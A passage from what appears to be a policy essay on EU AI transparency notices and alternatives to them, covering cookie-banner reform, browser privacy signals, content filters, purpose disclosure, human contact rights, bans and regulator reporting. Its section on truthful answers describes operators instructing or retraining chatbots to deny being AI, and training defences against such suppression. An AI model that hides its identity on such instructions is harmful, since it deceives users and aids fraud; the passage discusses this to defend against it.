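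Requiring companies to test whether people understand their notices might lead them to test the wrong thing. Most people can understand "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person." In the text chatbot example, raising understanding from 70% to 100% would increase the share of people helped only from 1.7% to 2.4%. Study participants are also more attentive than a tired traveller with a cancelled flight. A company could pass a comprehension test with a notice that its customers never see, and cite the result in its defence. Small publishers would find even a cheap test burdensome if they had to repeat it for every label.

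These objections count against testing every notice and against tests that show people a notice and ask what it means. They are much weaker against tests in which people do an ordinary task, such as claiming a refund or scrolling through a feed, and learn only at the end that the questions are about the notice. The food rule is the best model for AI. Authorities would test a few standard notices and labels under realistic conditions and publish the results. A company that used one unchanged, in the position tested, would not need its own test. A company that preferred its own design would have to show that people noticed and understood it at least as well. Realistic telephone voices should always need a test, because a caller who misses the opening sentence has no on-screen notice to correct the mistake. Any major redesign should also require a new test, because the earlier results would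 be for a notice no longer in use.

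## What could protect people better than another notice?

Even a notice that passes every test leaves people to protect themselves. The EU has spent the past year arguing over whether people should be able to answer cookie requests once, in their browser, instead of on every website.

### The plan to replace cookie banners

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included two new articles for the GDPR. Article 88a would require websites to let people refuse with one click, then wait six months before asking again. Article 88b would have made most banners unnecessary. Dachwitz (2026) explains in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners") that people would set their preferences in a browser, an operating system or a separate program, which would automatically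 send them to each website. Websites would have to respect these preferences, but news media could ignore them because the Commission did not want to endanger their advertising income.

In June 2026, Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's negotiations between member states, dropped Article 88b from the Council's draft. By August, governments were discussing a longer list of exempt cookies instead of an end to banners (Newman, 2026, *EU's cookie-banner overhaul stalls amid competing interests*). On 21 October, EU ambassadors agreed a Council position that deletes both articles (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Cookie rules would stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with six purposes that need no consent, including counting a website's audience and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page someone is reading. After a refusal, a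 website would have to wait four months before asking again.

The exemptions would remove banners from some websites, but a site that tracks people for advertising would still need one. The four-month wait would be binding, but it is shorter than the six months that France's CNIL already recommends. If someone who doesn't want tracking has a 10% chance of clicking "accept" by mistake or out of impatience each time a banner appears, the chance that they accept at least once in a year is 19% with a banner every six months and 27% with one every four months.

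None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late October. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package.

### Why governments and campaigners disagree

Several governments gave their reasons in written comments, collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026). Germany and Luxembourg wanted a study of the effects first. Germany listed 14 questions for the study, including how many banners a waiting period would prevent and what it would cost publishers. Poland feared that a few large technology companies would end up controlling people's consent. The Netherlands replied that the Commission had assessed such signals in 2017 and found them the most suitable solution. Finland called the deletion a missed opportunity.

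Industry groups share Poland's worry. In an open letter, Alliance Digitale (2026) warned that moving privacy choices to browsers would strengthen large platforms. Creatives Unite's *Publishers Warn Brussels Cookie Reforms Hand The Keys to Google And Apple* reports that publishers and broadcasters made a similar complaint, because a setting in Chrome or Safari could override whatever a publisher asked its readers. The privacy group noyb answers that the proposal exempted media. The exemption addresses the complaint about browsers, but not publishers' separate objection to the six-month wait.

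Google, which makes Chrome, also wanted Article 88b deleted. A company that expected to gain power from the signal would not normally lobby against it, but Google also sells advertising and may have expected to lose more in that business than it gained through Chrome.

The best legal objection to a general browser setting comes from a joint position of Polish business chambers, published by Lewiatan (2026). Consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, so the setting can be used to refuse consent for every website but can hardly be used to give valid consent. The Commission responded by letting people consent website by website and purpose by purpose. That makes consent easier to defend, but someone still has to ask for it. The most legally careful version of the setting would therefore also save people the least effort.

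In noyb's *Open Letter* of 10 September 2026, nineteen organisations, businesses and academics called for the signal's return. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which supports the campaign, described the signal as the only part of the package meant to make consumers' lives simpler. The digital rights network EDRi also joined, although in March EDRi (2026) had argued that changes of this kind needed a full legislative proposal and belonged in ePrivacy law, not in a simplification package.

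According to noyb, the signal would save Europeans hundreds of millions of hours a year. For 450 million people, that is roughly half an hour to two hours each. Noyb also claims that only 3% to 10% of people want tracking, which is hard to reconcile with the French experiment, where about half of participants said they were comfortable sharing their data. But the case for the signal doesn't depend on how many people would refuse tracking. In Farronato and colleagues' American estimates, a single choice in the browser was worth more to users than any banner, mostly because it saved time.

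### Why Do Not Track failed

Browsers introduced a similar signal, Do Not Track, more than 15 years ago. Users could tick a box to have their browser ask every website they visited not to track them. Advertisers ignored the request, and no law required them to honor it. Germany has since created a legal framework for services that manage people's consent, but it also lets websites ignore the services' signals. By June 2026, the German data protection commissioner had certified one such service.

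Global Privacy Control works almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser sends each website a signal not to sell or share the user's data. The difference is that businesses covered by California's privacy law must obey it, and according to noyb's letter, many other US states also require websites to respect such signals. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case that included an allegation that it ignored the signal.

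In its submission to the Commission, Google called Article 88b "a proven-failed architecture" (quoted by Heer, 2026, in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*). If Google was referring to Do Not Track, it left out that Do Not Track failed mainly because its signal was not binding. Article 88b would have made the signal binding.

However, Global Privacy Control is only a partial model for Europe. American law generally lets a website track people until they object, so an opt-out signal changes what the website may do. In the EU, a website already needs consent before it tracks someone, so the main benefit of a signal would be to end the consent requests. A signal also wouldn't guarantee compliance, because websites would still have to switch off their tracking scripts, which many fail to do when someone clicks "reject".

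### What could take the work off AI users?

AI transparency notices don't ask for a decision, so a browser can't answer them for the user. But software, companies or regulators could take over other parts of the work of protecting people. For each measure, the table shows which of the five conditions (present, noticed, understood, new, able to act) would no longer depend on the user or on a notice.

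| Measure | Conditions it takes care of | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that read machine-readable marks | Noticed, understood, able to act | People who remove marks or use tools that add none; platforms that strip them |
| A truthful answer when someone asks | Present, noticed, and new for anyone unsure | Operators who instruct or retrain a model to lie |
| Binding disclosure of purpose and sponsor | New | Deployers who describe their purpose vaguely or falsely |
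| A right to reach a human | Able to act | Companies with long queues or staff who can't decide anything |
| Bans on harmful practices | All five | Offenders whom authorities can't find or reach |
| Reports to regulators and researchers | All five, if an authority acts on them | Companies that report selectively; authorities that don't check |

### Filtering by preference

With the marks that Article 50(2) requires, a browser or platform could hide AI-made videos or put a large label on them, according to a setting the user chooses once. In late 2025, TikTok and Pinterest announced settings that let users see less AI content. Unlike Do Not Track, a filter in the user's browser could work without the website's cooperation, because the browser itself could hide a marked video.

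But the filter needs a mark it can read. Gausen and colleagues point out that several parties share responsibility for this, because the developer must add a mark that survives compression and changes of file format, and the platform must check it and display the result. If the platform doesn't, users have to find a checking tool and learn to interpret its results. A filter relying on the platforms' own detection would have let through 23 of the 59 AI-made files in the September 2026 upload test. Filters would help even less on the telephone, where detecting synthetic speech during a live call is an open problem, according to Gausen and colleagues.

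A filter, like a label, sorts content by how it was made, not by whether it misleads. So it is more useful to people who just want to avoid AI content than to people worried about deception.

### A truthful answer to a direct question

Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model itself, so that it says it is an AI whenever someone asks, even when it is playing a character. They distinguish a model's identity from its role. A model could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?", because software can play those parts, but not to "Are you a human?" This distinction protects role-play, though a lonely user confused about what the companion is might ask about its role instead of its identity.

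An AI system that truthfully says what it is when asked informs people when they start to wonder, without interrupting anyone who already knows. This also works on the telephone. In its guidelines, the European Commission already expects chatbots to answer truthfully, but Gausen and colleagues found that an operator's instructions can easily prevent this.

Gausen and colleagues suggest several remedies that developers already use for other safety rules. Training can reward honest answers about identity. It can also expose a model to instructions designed to suppress disclosure, so that it learns to let operators change its tone and personality but not its honesty about being an AI. A separate filter can check answers before users receive them. They also considered a standard password, such as "AI alert", that would always trigger disclosure, but rejected it because many people would not know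 it and attackers would know exactly which phrase to train a model to ignore.

These measures would stop a careless business from switching off disclosure by accident. They are weaker against fraudsters, who can download a model and retrain it. Some victims will also never ask whether they are hearing a machine. A parent who hears their child's cloned voice pleading for a ransom is unlikely to check. Gausen and colleagues argue that reliable disclosure would still make fraud harder, because criminals would have to risk being asked or spend effort on suppressing the answer. At present, they can suppress it with a single sentence of instructions.

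### Disclosing purpose and sponsor

EU law already requires political advertisements to carry more than a label. Under Regulation 2024/900, they must also name their sponsor and, if the advertiser uses personal data to choose who sees them, explain the main criteria for that choice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose applying the same reasoning to persuasive chatbots, in addition to the AI-identity notice. In their experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved its influence.

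The researchers wrote that disclosure themselves, and it was true, but a real company would write its own. An insurer could instruct its chatbot to sell the most expensive policy and tell customers that it "helps you find the right cover". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An authority would need dated copies of the instructions the chatbot used, to compare with what customers read. Even then, it could miss an aim that the developer had trained into the model instead of including it in the instructions.

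Political advertising also shows that a demanding rule can drive out the companies most likely to obey it. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU around October 2025, when most of the regulation began to apply, and both cited legal uncertainty. A similar rule for chatbots could lead reputable campaigns to stop using them while covert campaigns continued. People would also see more notices. Both problems would be smaller if the duty covered only chatbots instructed to persuade or sell, and not those that just answer questions about things like opening hours.

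### A right to reach a human

Customers who learn that they are talking to an AI may want a person instead. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have given consumers a right to human intervention when a company uses tools such as chatbots. A narrower rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, lets people contest certain decisions that a computer makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit, and have a person review them. Article 22 doesn't cover most helpdesk conversations, and Luxembourg complained in its comments to the Council of the EU that the article offers limited legal clarity.

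A general right would also help people who miss the notice. A traveller may ask for a human because the chatbot has misunderstood the question three times, without caring whether it is an AI. For people who read the notice, the right would make it easier to meet the last of the five conditions, being able to act on what they learned. In the invented example of the text chatbot, half of the people who learned something from the notice could act on it. If all of them could, the share of people the notice helped would double from 1.7% to 3.4%.

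A company could comply with the rule but defeat its purpose, for example by making people wait an hour for an employee who reads out the chatbot's answer. A useful rule would therefore limit the wait and require that the employee has authority to change the outcome. Customers would pay some of the staffing cost through higher prices, so the case for the rule is strongest for complaints, refunds and other matters where a wrong answer is expensive. There seems to be no experiment on how much a right to reach an employee improves what customers get, though companies could easily measure it from their own records.

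### Limits that apply whatever the notice says

A label on a sexual deepfake tells viewers that the picture is fake, but it does nothing for the person depicted. The Council's position on this year's amendments to the AI Act included a ban on AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, according to Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update*. Such a ban aims to prevent the harmful picture from being made, so protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing or understanding a label.

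The AI Act already uses bans alongside notices. A shop that uses AI to read customers' emotions must tell them, but an employer generally may not read its workers' emotions at all, even if it tells them. The difference makes sense because workers usually can't go elsewhere, as shoppers often can. The Digital Services Act similarly bans online platforms from targeting advertisements at children by profiling them, even if a child clicks "agree" on a consent banner.

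Bans only work for harms that lawmakers can define. The AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a chatbot that persuades a thousand people to take a slightly worse refund may never reach that threshold. A wider ban could also prohibit ordinary advertising or health campaigns. Authorities also have to find the offender, and the maker of an anonymous deepfake is as hard to find under a ban as under the labelling rules. A ban on building or offering certain tools is easier to enforce because there are fewer tool makers than users, but it can't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

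### Reporting to regulators instead of customers

Some information about a chatbot would help an expert but not a customer trying to get a refund. A company could report that information to an authority instead of showing it during the chat. The report could cover how many conversations carried a notice, how often customers asked for a human and what instructions the chatbot had. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots in California will have to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that includes how often they referred users to crisis services.

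When a company loses personal data, the GDPR already requires it to notify the regulator unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. AI rules could similarly require companies to tell customers the facts they can act on and give regulators the rest.

Reports can also go unread or measure the wrong thing. For example, the moderation reports that platforms file in the public EU database don't show what share of deepfakes carried a label. A better reporting rule would specify the measurement, such as the share of AI-made test files a platform labels correctly, and give independent researchers enough access to repeat it. The authority would also need the staff to investigate bad results, because a passive regulator can miss a lot, as New York City's hiring law shows.

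### Why keep simple notices?

Most of these alternatives need new laws, better technology or larger authorities, while a line of text saying that a chatbot is an AI is available now and costs very little. Gausen and colleagues agree that such notices are technically easy, but warn that checking them is harder because chatbots appear in so many apps, websites and phone systems. They also want to keep the notices alongside truthful answers to people who ask, because a notice can inform those who would never think to ask.

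The weak average effects in experiments don't rule out a large benefit for a few people. Only about 2% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants didn't already know they were talking to an AI. Even if the notice had eliminated the chatbot's 12.6-point influence on them, the average influence would have fallen by only about 0.25 points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

Whether helping so few people justifies showing the notice to everyone depends on how much time it takes. In the invented text chatbot example, 480,000 of a million customers notice the message. If each spends five seconds on it, that is about 670 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes for each of the 17,000 people it helps. For the realistic voice, it is about 16 seconds per person helped. That seems reasonable when the person might otherwise give bank details to a machine, but a pop-up that everyone had to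 dismiss would take far more time.

Notices also make enforcement simpler. An authority enforcing Article 50(1) only has to show that a notice was missing and that it wasn't obvious people were dealing with an AI, while California's 2019 bot law requires the state to prove an intention to mislead. A company that writes "not a person" on its chatbot also gives its own staff a clear statement to check against the product.

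A notice can also make the other measures more useful. For example, someone who thinks a synthetic voice belongs to an employee has no reason to ask for a human.
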